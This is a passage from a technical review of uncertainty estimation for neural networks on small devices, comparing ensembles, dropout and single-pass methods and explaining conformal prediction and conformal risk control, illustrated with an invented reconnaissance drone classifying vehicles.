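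The extra passes improved results only slightly on ImageNet. Using six networks instead of one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 76.8% and the score for spotting wrong labels from 0.861 to 0.862. The score comparison is not exact, because the score for six networks can use disagreement between them and a single network's cannot. On CIFAR-10, dropout on ResNet-50 improved that score from 0.937 to 0.947 but took seven times as long as a plain pass. Vadera and colleagues suggest that a user might reasonably choose the plain network for ImageNet.

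### Microcontrollers

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) presents an ensemble designed for chips with a few hundred kilobytes of storage. During training, small classifiers read features from intermediate layers of the network. The training procedure repeatedly copies their weights into extra output heads at the end of the network so that the heads differ. The device stores the heads but not the small classifiers, and it averages the heads' scores in a single pass.

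The QUTE paper reports tests on two STM32 boards with ResNet-8, a small network for CIFAR-10 images. On the larger board, which has 2 MB of flash and runs at 216 MHz, the plain network took 58 ms, QUTE took 60 ms and a full ensemble of two networks took 116 ms. The full ensemble had the lowest calibration error at 1.5%, compared with 2.5% for QUTE and 4.9% for the plain network. QUTE therefore achieved about 70% of the full ensemble's improvement in calibration while taking about 3% longer than the plain network.

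The smaller board has 256 KB of flash and runs at 80 MHz. QUTE fitted and took 298 ms, but the ensemble of two and the early-exit ensemble were both too large. The early-exit ensemble was 270 KB over, so only a redesign would help. The ensemble of two was 1.9 KB over, and a developer could probably make it fit by trimming the program slightly. At the boards' typical power, a plain pass uses about 7 mJ on the smaller board and 17 mJ on the larger one, so a ground sensor that can wait 0.3 seconds may do better with the slower board.

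Ghanathe and Wilton also tested QUTE as a monitor that raises an alarm when average confidence over the last 100 inputs falls. The alarm is meant to detect a drop in accuracy, such as one caused by a fogged lens. On corrupted speech, QUTE scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for the plain network and 0.57 for the ensemble. The gain is modest, and such a monitor could not identify which individual answers were wrong.

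*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025), another single-pass method, compares each answer with recent ones, using a history of 16 frames for images. Its uncertainty score rises when the class scores, features or label differ from those one, two and four frames earlier, or when confidence is low. On the drone, this could flag a vehicle whose label keeps switching between tank and fuel truck, and it would add almost no computation, but it would not flag a harvester that looks like a tank in every frame.

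TCUQ's threshold uses no labels in the field. By default, it marks roughly the most uncertain 10% of frames, whether the network misclassifies 2% or 40% of all frames. The threshold therefore controls how often the device abstains but does not guarantee coverage, even though it is called conformal.

The timings for TCUQ are hard to trust. For the same board, network and method, one table gives 59.5 ms and another gives 8.9 ms. In the second table, TCUQ runs faster than the plain network on the small board (48 ms against 53 ms), although it does everything the plain network does and more. The reported 5.7 mJ in 8.9 ms implies 0.64 W, more than twice the large board's typical power. Many of the quality figures for rival methods match Ghanathe and Wilton's, including the error margins, so they do not count as a second test. Even so, the method needs few enough resources to be worth trying.

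### Tests on larger hardware

More computation does not always give better uncertainty estimates. *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a report from a project funded by the Austrian grant programme netidee, compared four versions of the small object detector YOLO11n. The project trained them on street scenes in mostly clear weather and tested them on other datasets, including scenes with fog and rain. The version using plain confidence did best on the uncertainty measures, the evidential version came close, and the ensemble and dropout versions were clearly worse.

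On a server processor without a graphics card, the plain detector ran at about 21 images per second, the evidential version at 19, the ensemble at 16 and dropout at under 7. That processor is far more powerful than anything on a small drone. The ensemble duplicated only parts of the network, which kept it fast but may have made its members too similar. The result is a good reason to include plain confidence in every comparison, but it does not refute the evidence for full ensembles in classification.

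Extra passes do not produce a guarantee either. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tested networks for physics simulation on a V100, a data-centre processor. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 77% of the time with dropout and 52% with an ensemble of five. Conformal intervals of fixed width reached 88.9%, and a version that adjusted the width using 50 dropout passes per input reached 89.1%. The adjustment can make the intervals more informative, but it hardly changed how often they contained the true value, so the fixed-width version, which needs no sampling, is the better starting point for a small device.

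The members of a Tiny-Deep Ensemble differ only in their normalization layers. Ahmed and colleagues report its resource use relative to a single network, without naming a device or giving times in milliseconds. They say that any number of members takes as long as one ordinary forward pass, provided the hardware can process a batch. That holds only if the processor has enough idle units for the extra copies of the image. Under the rough batching model for the drone, five members would take 32 ms, leaving 1 ms of the frame for everything else.

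### Why the figures are hard to compare

Software can affect run time as much as the method does. On the TX2, the compiled ResNet-50 took 14 ms, and Qendro and colleagues' five-layer network took about as long in TensorFlow. Compilation may make the plain network several times faster without speeding up the uncertainty code as much, so a method that adds little time relative to the plain network in a research framework may add proportionally more after compilation.

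Some devices cannot run every operation. Both microcontroller studies omitted dropout from their device tests because it would need a special module. Compilers for larger devices often remove dropout layers because normal use does not need them. Developers can still apply dropout by storing a few fixed masks and multiplying by them. If the accelerator lacks some other operation, the device may have to send the data to the main processor and back, which can take longer than the operation itself.

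Published timings may also omit the number of passes. In Vadera and colleagues' table, dropout takes between 2.4 and 10 times as long as a plain pass on the image networks, but the table does not give the number of passes behind each figure. Counts of arithmetic operations, which Lafage and colleagues' software library reports, do not depend on the device, but they exclude the time spent fetching weights from memory and do not show whether a batch would fill idle units.

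Power mode and heat can easily hide the differences between methods. For example, changing the power mode in NVIDIA's ViT-Base benchmarks affected speed more than netidee's switch from the plain detector to the ensemble did.

Most of these studies report average latency, but whether a device meets its deadlines depends on its slowest passes. Suppose 99% of the drone's passes take 11.7 ms and 1% take 40 ms. The average is still 12 ms, yet at 30 frames a second the drone would miss a deadline about every three seconds. Lamaakal and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs with interrupts switched off, so nothing else could delay the processor. A sensor in the field also has to handle its radio, which can delay a pass.

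### What quantization and pruning do to the scores

Quantization stores weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, usually 8, which allow only 256 different values. Vadera and colleagues list it among TensorRT's optimizations but do not measure its effect on uncertainty separately. Simple arithmetic shows where quantization is likely to cause problems.

If 8-bit logits cover the range from −8 to 8, each step is 0.063 and rounding moves a logit by at most 0.031. In the worst case, this lowers the drone's tank score from 0.917 to 0.912, which hardly matters. Errors from earlier layers can add up to much more, and their size can only be found by testing.

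Rounding the softmax scores causes more problems. With steps of 1/256, the score of each of the six least likely classes in the tank example rises from 0.0062 to 0.0078, an error of about a quarter. Scores below 0.002 become zero, so developers can't take their logarithms to recover the logits, which they would need for temperature scaling. Many labels also end up with identical scores, which makes a conformal threshold coarser. Outputting the 8 logits at higher precision avoids these problems and takes almost no extra memory.

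Quantization can also erase differences between the members of an ensemble that share most of their weights. For example, two BatchEnsemble members might have multipliers of 1.001 and 1.003 for the same unit. If 8 bits cover the range from 0 to 2, both round to the same value. If this happened to enough multipliers, the members would agree more, and the reported epistemic uncertainty would fall only because of rounding.

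Pruning removes weights or whole channels to make a network smaller. The closest evidence on its effects comes from Ghanathe and Wilton, who trained networks of four sizes on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. The largest network was the most accurate on clean images, at 89%, but its calibration error on corrupted images was 43%. The next largest had 87% accuracy on clean images and a calibration error of 25% on corrupted ones.

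Average confidence fell more for the smallest network than for the largest in fog (30% versus 11%) but less with random noise (7% versus 13%), so smaller networks were not better in every respect. These networks were small from the start of training. A pruned network might keep the overconfidence of the large one it came from, so these results don't show that pruning improves calibration.

Running the drone's 1,000 calibration images through the final software takes about 12 seconds, or five minutes for ResNet-8 on the small STM32 board. When developers refit the temperature and conformal threshold, they can also count how many labels differ from the original network's.

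### A measurement procedure

1. Compile the network for the target device at the precision it will use in the field, together with the code that calculates the uncertainty.
2. Fix the power mode at the setting planned for the mission.
3. Install the module in its real housing, at the highest expected air temperature, and start the camera, detector and radio software.
4. Run a few hundred passes and discard their times, because the first ones include loading weights and reserving memory.
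5. Run for 30 minutes with the largest number of crops per frame that the requirement allows. Record the time from image to answer for every frame, along with the temperature and clock speed.
6. From the last ten minutes, report the 99th-percentile latency, the slowest frame and the share of frames that took longer than 33 ms.
7. Measure the energy drawn over the same period and divide it by the number of images. Repeat the run without the classifier to find its share.

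Ten minutes at 30 frames a second is 18,000 frames, so even if the 99th percentile latency is just under the deadline, up to 180 frames can miss it. The requirement should state what the drone does when a frame is late, such as keeping the previous answer or reporting none.

Lamaakal and colleagues' protocol is a reasonable model for measuring energy, despite their inconsistent results. They put a 0.1 ohm resistor in the supply line and sampled the current 25,000 times a second, which gives over 200 readings during a 9 ms pass. They also subtracted the power the board uses when idle. This is useful for comparing methods, but flight time depends on total power, because the battery also supplies the idle power.

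### Measured figures and estimates

The quality measures differ between tests, so the last column only allows comparisons within one test.

| Basis | Test | Method | Time per input | Memory or energy | Uncertainty quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Qendro and colleagues: TX2 and Nano, five layers | One-pass dropout | 9–19 ms | Up to 5% more memory | Log loss 2.6 |
| Measured | Same | Dropout, 3–30 passes | Up to 28 times one-pass dropout | No extra memory | Log loss 4.1 with 30 passes |
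| Measured | Same | Ensemble of 3–10 | 2–8 times one-pass dropout | Heavy swapping on the Nano above about five | Log loss 4.4 with ten |
| Measured | Vadera and colleagues: TX2, ResNet-50 | Plain | 14 ms | One set of weights | Spotting errors 0.861 |
| Measured | Same | Dropout | 76 ms | One set of weights | Spotting errors 0.848 |
| Measured | Same | Six sampled networks | 85 ms | Six sets of weights | Spotting errors 0.862 |
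| Measured | Ghanathe and Wilton: large STM32, ResNet-8 | Plain | 58 ms | 344 KB | Calibration error 4.9% |
| Measured | Same | QUTE | 60 ms | 355 KB | Calibration error 2.5% |
| Measured | Same | Early-exit ensemble | 65 ms | 736 KB | Calibration error 3.3% |
| Measured | Same | Ensemble of two | 116 ms | 423 KB | Calibration error 1.5% |
| Measured | Small STM32, ResNet-8 | Plain | 291 ms | 188 KB | Not given separately |
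| Measured | Same | QUTE | 298 ms | 201 KB | Not given separately |
| Measured, but inconsistent | Lamaakal and colleagues: large STM32, ResNet-8 | TCUQ | 59.5 or 8.9 ms | 356 KB, 5.7 mJ | Calibration error 2.4% |
| Measured | netidee: server processor, YOLO11n | Plain | 48 ms | Not given | Best |
| Measured | Same | Evidential | 53 ms | Not given | Close to best |
| Measured | Same | Partial ensemble | 63 ms | Not given | Clearly worse |
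| Measured | Same | Dropout | Over 140 ms | Not given | Clearly worse |
| Estimate | Ahmed and colleagues: ResNet-32, no device | Tiny-Deep Ensemble, batched | Same as plain | About the same memory as plain | No comparable figure |
| Estimate | Invented drone | Tiny-Deep Ensemble of five, batched | 32 ms | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Estimate | Invented drone | One-pass dropout | 14–24 ms | Not estimated | Not estimated |
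| Estimate | STM32 boards, from typical power | Plain ResNet-8 | As measured above | 17 mJ large, 7 mJ small | Not applicable |

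## Conformal prediction for a fixed classifier

In split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, developers use the calibration set to choose a score threshold, and the device rules out any label that scores below it. Applying the threshold takes so little computation that even the microcontrollers in Ghanathe and Wilton's tests could do it.

### From calibration images to a prediction set

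The procedure, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, has four steps:

1. Collect n labelled images from the conditions in which the classifier will work, and keep them out of training.
2. Run each image through the compiled network that the device will carry, and record the conformity score of its true label. The simplest choice is the label's softmax score.
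3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. At run time, list every label whose score is at or above the threshold.

For the drone, n is 1,000 and α is 0.1, so α(n + 1) is 100.1 and the threshold is the 100th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.30. Four crops might then give these sets:

| Crop | Softmax scores | Prediction set |
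|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a tank | Tank 0.92, fuel truck 0.05 | Tank |
| Truck in dust | Fuel truck 0.45, bus 0.38, tank 0.10 | Fuel truck, bus |
| Heavily blurred vehicle | About 0.125 for every class | Empty |
| Combine harvester | Tank 0.92, fuel truck 0.05 | Tank |

An empty set always counts as a miss. Empty sets become common when a network's accuracy exceeds the coverage target, because the threshold then has to exclude some correct top labels. Developers can raise the target, for example to 99%, or program the device to report the top label whenever the set is empty. The second option can only increase coverage.

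The harvester gets the same prediction set as the real tank. The harvester's true class is not among the eight, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to it. The guarantee also applies only to crops, so it does not cover vehicles that the detector misses. The next section discusses those misses.

### The rank argument

The proof takes only a few lines. Add the score of a new crop's true label to the 1,000 calibration scores and sort all 1,001. If the examples are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,001 positions. The prediction set misses the true label only if the new score is below the threshold. In that case fewer than 100 calibration scores lie below the new one, so it must be in one of the first 100 positions. The chance of this is 100/1,001, or just under 10%. In general,

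P(set contains the true label) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

because k is never more than α(n + 1). Coverage also exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 percentage points for the drone. If some scores are equal, coverage can be higher but not lower, since the device keeps labels that exactly match the threshold.

The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds however accurate the network is, provided the enemy has not broken exchangeability.

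### How far one threshold can be off

Because the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, the one threshold that a programme calculates and then uses for months may give somewhat more or less. If the images are independent and no scores tie, the long-run coverage of a threshold follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k)

with standard deviation

√[k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))]

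With ties, the distribution is a lower bound, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a 90% target it gives:

| Calibration images | Position of threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st | 90.9% | 8.3 points |
| 50 | 5th | 90.2% | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 10th | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 125 | 12th | 90.5% | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 100th | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

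With 1,000 images, the chance that the drone's threshold has coverage below 88% is only about 2%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 enough for most purposes. However, coverage has a nearly even chance of being slightly below 90%, which a contract that requires "at least 90%" may not allow.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) deals with this by using the Beta distribution in reverse. The developers choose a confidence level, and the calculation gives the least cautious threshold that meets it. For 95% confidence that the drone's own threshold covers at least 90%, they would take the 85th smallest score instead of the 100th. Average coverage rises to 91.5% and the sets get a little larger, but this seems a small drawback because the developers can then make a statement about the actual device rather than an average over imaginary ones.

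### What the 90% leaves out

Coverage can differ widely between classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports 89.8% overall coverage for an ImageNet classifier calibrated for 90% on 50,000 images. The prediction sets contained the right label only 50.8% of the time for water jugs, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos. Coverage can also differ between operating conditions. A drone that flies 90% of its missions by day and the rest at dusk could have 95% coverage in daylight and 45% at dusk and still meet a 90% target overall.

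The theorem also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for an individual image. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) note in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that no method can guarantee this for every possible input without strong assumptions about the data. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the correct class.

The guarantee also does not limit the size of the sets. If the conformity score were random noise, the sets would contain random labels and would have to include 7.2 of the 8 on average to reach 90% coverage.

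Under a rule such as "break off unless the set contains only one label", the drone can be wrong more often than overall coverage suggests. Suppose 1,000 crops produce 600 single-label sets, of which 80 are wrong, and 400 larger sets, of which 20 omit the true class. Overall coverage is 90%, but the drone would be wrong in 13% of the cases where it acted.

Zwart shows for two-class problems that thresholds with similar coverage can give quite different rates of single-label answers, abstentions and errors. The remedy is to freeze the threshold and count these outcomes on fresh labelled images, as in the direct test of an error rate described earlier. Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest grouping test images by the size of their prediction sets and reporting the lowest coverage in any group, which would reveal the low coverage of the single-label sets in this example.

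### A separate threshold for each class

To get 90% coverage for every class, developers can run the procedure once per class. The tank threshold comes only from calibration images of tanks, and at run time the device compares each label's score with that label's own threshold. Coverage within each class also stays the same when the mix of vehicles changes, such as when a drone moves from a supply road to a sector full of tanks, as long as the vehicles of each class look the same as before.

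However, each threshold then depends on fewer images. Position k must be at least 1, so a class needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, no finite threshold can give the guarantee, so the device must include that label in every set.

Calibrating with only these minimums is risky. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with 10 images has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. If the drone's 1,000 images are split evenly, each class has 125, and the standard deviation of its coverage is 2.6 points. If only 5% of the images show fuel trucks, that class has 50 images and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Fifty images are too few for a 99% target, so every set would include "fuel truck". It therefore makes sense to collect calibration images by class rather than in proportion to how often each vehicle appears.

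When some classes are too rare for this, Ding and colleagues group classes whose scores have similar distributions and calculate one threshold per group. The guarantee then holds on average over the group, and for each class only if the distributions match. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) offers another compromise, setting the threshold for each class between the class's own threshold and the common one. Both papers address problems with hundreds or thousands of classes. With 8 vehicle types, collecting another 50 images of fuel trucks is probably simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

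*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) predicts thresholds for classes with no calibration images. It compares the last layer's weights for each of these classes with those for other classes, since classes with similar weights are easy to confuse. On ImageNet, coverage of the worst such class rose by 5.8 points with sets of the same average size, although the uncertainty range was 0.6 to 11.0 points. The method needs labelled images of at least 11 classes when it uses all nine of its class descriptors, so the drone could not use it in that form.

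They also found, more usefully here, that they could not show any improvement in worst-class coverage with fewer than about 35 test images per class, even when they chose thresholds using the test labels. Worst-class coverage is noisy in small tests. If all 8 of the drone's classes had a true coverage of 90% and the testers had ten images of each, there would be a 91% chance that at least one class scored 80% or lower.

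### Adaptive scores: APS and RAPS

A single cut-off on the softmax score treats blurred crops badly. When all eight scores are near 0.125, a threshold of 0.30 gives an empty set, although this is the crop for which the drone should list the most possibilities. Romano and colleagues proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) to correct this. For each label, the device adds up the softmax scores from the highest-ranked class down to that label:

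s(y) = p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₎

where r is the rank of label y. This total is high when the label fits badly, so the order reverses. The threshold is the 100th largest total among the drone's calibration images, and a label is in the set if its total is no higher.

Suppose this threshold is 0.95. The clear tank has a total of 0.92 for "tank" and 0.97 for "fuel truck", so its set is still just "tank". For the truck in dust, the totals for the first three labels are 0.45, 0.83 and 0.93, so its set contains all three. The blurred crop gets a set of seven labels instead of none.

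In the original version, a random number decides whether to include the last label, which brings coverage down to almost exactly the target. A tester who runs the same crop twice could get different sets. For a weapon or sensor that has to pass an acceptance test, it seems better to leave out the randomness and accept slightly larger sets.

APS can produce very large sets when there are many classes, because hundreds of tiny scores may separate the true label from the top. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for low rank:

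s(y) = p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₎ + λ × max(0, r − k₀)

With λ = 0.1 and k₀ = 2, the total rises by 0.1 for the third label and 0.2 for the fourth. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports that both methods had almost exact coverage on ImageNet, and that RAPS had much smaller sets on average. With 8 classes there is no long tail of tiny scores to cut off, so the benefit should be much smaller. Developers also have to choose λ and k₀ on separate images from those used to set the threshold.

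### Ensemble, Laplace and evidential outputs as scores

The rank argument works for any score, but *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) notes that the sets tend to be smaller when the score suits the problem. If a method from an earlier section supplies the score, its weaknesses therefore cost efficiency rather than coverage:

| Method | Conformity score for label y |
|---|---|
| Ensemble or dropout | Softmax score averaged over the passes |
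| Last-layer Laplace | Softmax score after the probit correction |
| Evidential network | Mean class probability, α_y / S |

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, applying conformal prediction to a Bayesian model's class probabilities gives the smallest prediction sets on average of any conformal method with the same coverage, provided the model's assumptions are true. The coverage guarantee still holds if they are false, though the sets may be larger than necessary.

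The conformal score must differ between labels. Mutual information and the evidential uncertainty K/S each give one number for the whole crop, so developers can't use them to choose which labels to list, but can use them to sort crops into groups. For example, developers could fix a cut-off for mutual information in advance and calculate one threshold for crops above it and another for those below. Coverage is then at least 90% on average in both groups. With 500 calibration images per group, the standard deviation of coverage in each group is 1.3 percentage points. This suits an uncertainty measure that ranks crops well but has no reliable scale.

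### Why video frames are not separate examples

A drone recording 30 frames a second can collect 1,000 images of one parked truck in 33 seconds, but a threshold calibrated on them could be far off for the next vehicle. The frames resemble each other much more than they resemble an image of a new truck, so they are not exchangeable with it.

A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of the loss. With m frames of each vehicle and a correlation of ρ between frames of the same vehicle, n frames are worth about

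n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Suppose the drone's 1,000 images are 20 frames each of 50 vehicles, with ρ = 0.5. They are then worth about 95 images, and the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 points instead of 0.9.

The safest approach is to use one randomly chosen frame per vehicle, even if this leaves far fewer than 1,000 images. Developers should also put each recording entirely in either the calibration set or the test set. If frames of the same truck end up in both, the test may show 90% coverage that the drone will not achieve on new vehicles.

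Correlation between frames also matters in use, because 90% coverage could mean that the sets omit the right label in one frame in ten for every truck, or in every frame for one truck in ten. Combining sets does not solve this. If the drone kept only the labels that appeared in all of five consecutive sets, coverage could fall as low as 50%. It is better to average the scores over the five frames and set the threshold on five-frame averages, with one sequence per calibration vehicle. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) applied a related idea to classifying individual pixels in satellite and aerial images, where standard sets were often unusually large. Using information from neighbouring pixels made them smaller.

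### Tests on aerial, satellite and radar images

The published test most like the drone example is *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, by Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025). It used 224 by 224 images from drone videos of seven kinds of scene, including fires, floods and traffic collisions, and took only the middle frame of each video. There were 386 training images, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. Pourkamali-Anaraki retrained just the last layer of three standard networks and repeated the whole process 50 times with different splits. With a 90% target and no temperature scaling, the average coverage and set size were:

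| Network | Softmax score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 91%, 1.75 labels | 95%, 2.48 labels | 95%, 2.59 labels |
| DenseNet-121 | 90%, 1.84 labels | 94%, 2.61 labels | 94%, 2.82 labels |
| ResNet-152 | 89%, 1.62 labels | 93%, 2.29 labels | 93%, 2.45 labels |

MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million weights and ResNet-152 has 60 million, yet their average set sizes differed by only 0.13 labels with the plain softmax score. That is encouraging for small devices. RAPS gave slightly larger sets than APS, as one might expect with so few classes.

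The comparison is somewhat unfair to both adaptive scores, because they exceeded the coverage target by 3 to 5 points and higher coverage requires larger sets. They probably exceeded it because the software included the label at which the running total crossed the threshold. Adjusting the methods to the same coverage first would make the comparison fair.

Coverage varied by about 3 points between splits, and it fell to 83% in one split with MobileNetV2 and the softmax score. The Beta distribution for 261 calibration images, combined with chance variation in 112 test images, predicts a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so this spread does not indicate a fault.

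Temperature scaling reduced the APS sets for MobileNetV2 from 2.48 to 2.30 labels but increased those for ResNet-152 from 2.29 to 2.50. Pourkamali-Anaraki fitted the temperature on the same images as the conformal threshold, which strictly breaks exchangeability. Coverage changed by only about one percentage point, so this seems to have little effect when only one parameter is fitted.

A satellite study asked whether growing prediction sets could warn that conditions have changed. In *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, used satellite images of 10 types of land cover. They calibrated APS on 3,120 clean images and then added simulated sensor noise at five levels of severity. The average numbers of labels per set at a 90% target were:

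| Network | No noise | Mildest Gaussian noise | Strongest Gaussian noise | Strongest impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 3.22 | 6.39 | 6.93 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With ResNet50, the prediction sets tripled in size at the mildest noise level, which a device could easily detect without labels. InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 stayed confident at every noise level, so their sets hardly changed. Bhattacharjee and Jung therefore recommend a network that becomes uncertain rather than one that remains overconfident.

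The paper reports set sizes but not coverage under noise. Where sets contain about one label, coverage is roughly the accuracy of the top label, so if noise made InceptionV3 less accurate, its coverage would have fallen without a change in set size to signal it. The MobileNetV2 row also needs some caution, because its figures at the 95% and 80% targets are almost identical to InceptionV3's, which suggests a copying error. A drone programme could still use average set size as an alarm that needs little computation, but only after checking that its own network's sets grow on dusty or noisy images.

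Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, built prediction sets for automatic target recognition in radar images, including the open-set case, where some vehicles belong to none of the trained classes. They had little measured radar data for training and calibration, and relied on transfer learning, which reuses what a network has learned from other data. The sets are meant to include the true target at an error rate the user chooses. A set can include the true target only if it belongs to a trained class, so an open-set system also needs a way to reject unknown vehicles.

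Conformal methods can help set that rejection rule. Developers choose a score that should be high for unfamiliar objects, such as one based on feature density, and set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of familiar vehicles exceed it. The same rank argument guarantees this false alarm rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of harvesters, because the calibration set contains none. Angelopoulos and Bates give a procedure that controls false alarms and coverage together, for instance at most 5% false alarms and at least 90% coverage among the crops that pass. The drone's developers still need to measure the share of unknown vehicles caught, using photographs of as many likely confusers as they can collect.

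## Conformal risk control for object detectors

The example drone's crops come from a detector, the network that finds vehicles in the full camera frame and draws a box around each one. A detector can miss a vehicle, report one that is not there, draw a box that cuts off part of the vehicle, or give the wrong class. Prediction sets address only the last of these failures. If the detector misses 3 tanks in 10 and the sets contain the right label for 90% of the rest, only 63% of all tanks get a set with the right label.

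Detectors such as YOLO, a widely used family of fast networks, propose thousands of boxes per image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then removes near-duplicates and drops every box below a confidence threshold. Default thresholds do not guarantee any limit on the share of vehicles missed. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that this share stays below a stated limit on average.

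### Choosing a setting from an average loss

The developers first define a loss between 0 and B for each image, for instance the share of its vehicles that the detector misses. They also need a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises. Here λ can be 1 minus the confidence threshold, so that a higher λ keeps more boxes and the loss can only fall. With n labelled calibration images, they choose the smallest λ for which

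n/(n+1) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

If the images are exchangeable and the most cautious setting keeps the loss at or below α, the expected loss on a new image is at most α. The term B/(n+1) allows for the new image having the worst possible loss. The proof extends the rank argument for prediction sets. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise.

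With B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration set can be at most 0.0955 with 200 images and 0.055 with 20. As with prediction sets, a 10% error level requires at least nine images.

The drone's 1,000 calibration images are crops, so they cannot show what the detector missed. Suppose the developers label 200 full frames as well and get these invented results:

| Confidence threshold | Average share of vehicles missed | False boxes per frame |
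|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.098 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.090 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 6.0 |

They have to use a threshold of 0.15, because the loss at 0.20 is below 10% but above the 9.55% limit. If they had only 20 frames with the same averages, they would have to lower the threshold to 0.05 and accept six false boxes per frame. Labelling more frames can therefore reduce false alarms without changing the detector.

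Some missions need a simpler loss. Angelopoulos and Bates apply the rule to a network that lists the types of object in a photograph, and limit the average share of types it leaves out. This limit could suit a satellite that transmits only such a list. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls how often a small detector fails to raise an alarm for an image, which is closer to what an unattended ground sensor needs.

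### When more caution can raise the loss

The share of reported boxes that are false can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Suppose a frame has two vehicles, and the detector's three most confident boxes are a vehicle at 0.9, a bush at 0.8 and the other vehicle at 0.7. Lowering the threshold past each score in turn gives a false share of 0, then a half, then a third.

The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The rule always picks a setting at least as cautious as the one the developers would have picked with the new image included in the calibration data, so under this condition the guarantee covers the new image. If more caution can raise the loss, the rule may stop at a bad setting that passed by chance, and trying more settings makes this more likely.

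Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work through an extreme case. Each of m settings has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and only one final setting is safe. If q is the chance that a bad setting passes, the expected loss is

p × (1 − (1 − q)^m)

With p = 0.2, a target of α = 0.1 and 20 calibration images, the chance q that a given bad setting passes calibration is 6.9%. The expected loss is then 10.2% with ten bad settings and almost 20%, twice the target, with a hundred. With 200 images, it is only about 0.1% even with a hundred bad settings. Real detectors should be less prone to exceeding the target than this example, because neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same boxes.

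One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises as the settings become more cautious, but it may be much higher than the real loss. Aldirawi and colleagues instead lower the target by an amount that depends on the number of settings and images. With 100 settings and 1,000 images, the reduction is 5.6 percentage points, so a 10% target becomes 4.4%. With 200 images, the reduction is 12.6 points, which is more than the target itself, so the drone's developers could not use this method.

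They compared these remedies on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, with a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for reporting more than three boxes. The target was 0.33, and each of 3,000 random splits had 2,500 calibration images.

| Method | Splits with test loss above target | Boxes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 48% | 5.1 |
| Worst-case loss | 2% | 12.6 |
| Lowered target | 1% | 8.7 |

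The standard rule's average loss was close to the target, so about half of the splits should land above it. The 48% is therefore not evidence that the rule failed. The other two methods do better mostly because they include a safety margin. The theorem behind the lowered target requires a fallback setting whose loss is no higher than that target, here about 0.29. The fallback's measured loss was about 0.32, so the theorem probably does not cover the good result.

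### Setting the filter, then the margin and labels

A detector has at least three settings to calibrate: the confidence filter, the margin added around each box and the cut-off for labels. The filter affects the other two, because it decides which boxes are left to widen and label. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate them in order on a single set of images:

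1. Choose a confidence threshold with the rule above, for use on the device. Choose a second one without the B/(n+1) term, which keeps the same boxes or fewer.
2. Apply the second threshold to the calibration images and match each true object to one of the remaining boxes.
3. Find the smallest margin that keeps the location loss within its own target.
4. Find the strictest label cut-off that keeps the label loss within its target.

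Calibrating the margin and labels on fewer boxes than the device will keep is slightly pessimistic, which compensates for using the same images twice. The location and label targets must each exceed the filter's target by at least 1/(n+1). The sum of the location and label targets bounds the expected value of the larger of the two losses on an image, so setting both targets to 5% gives a joint bound of 10%.

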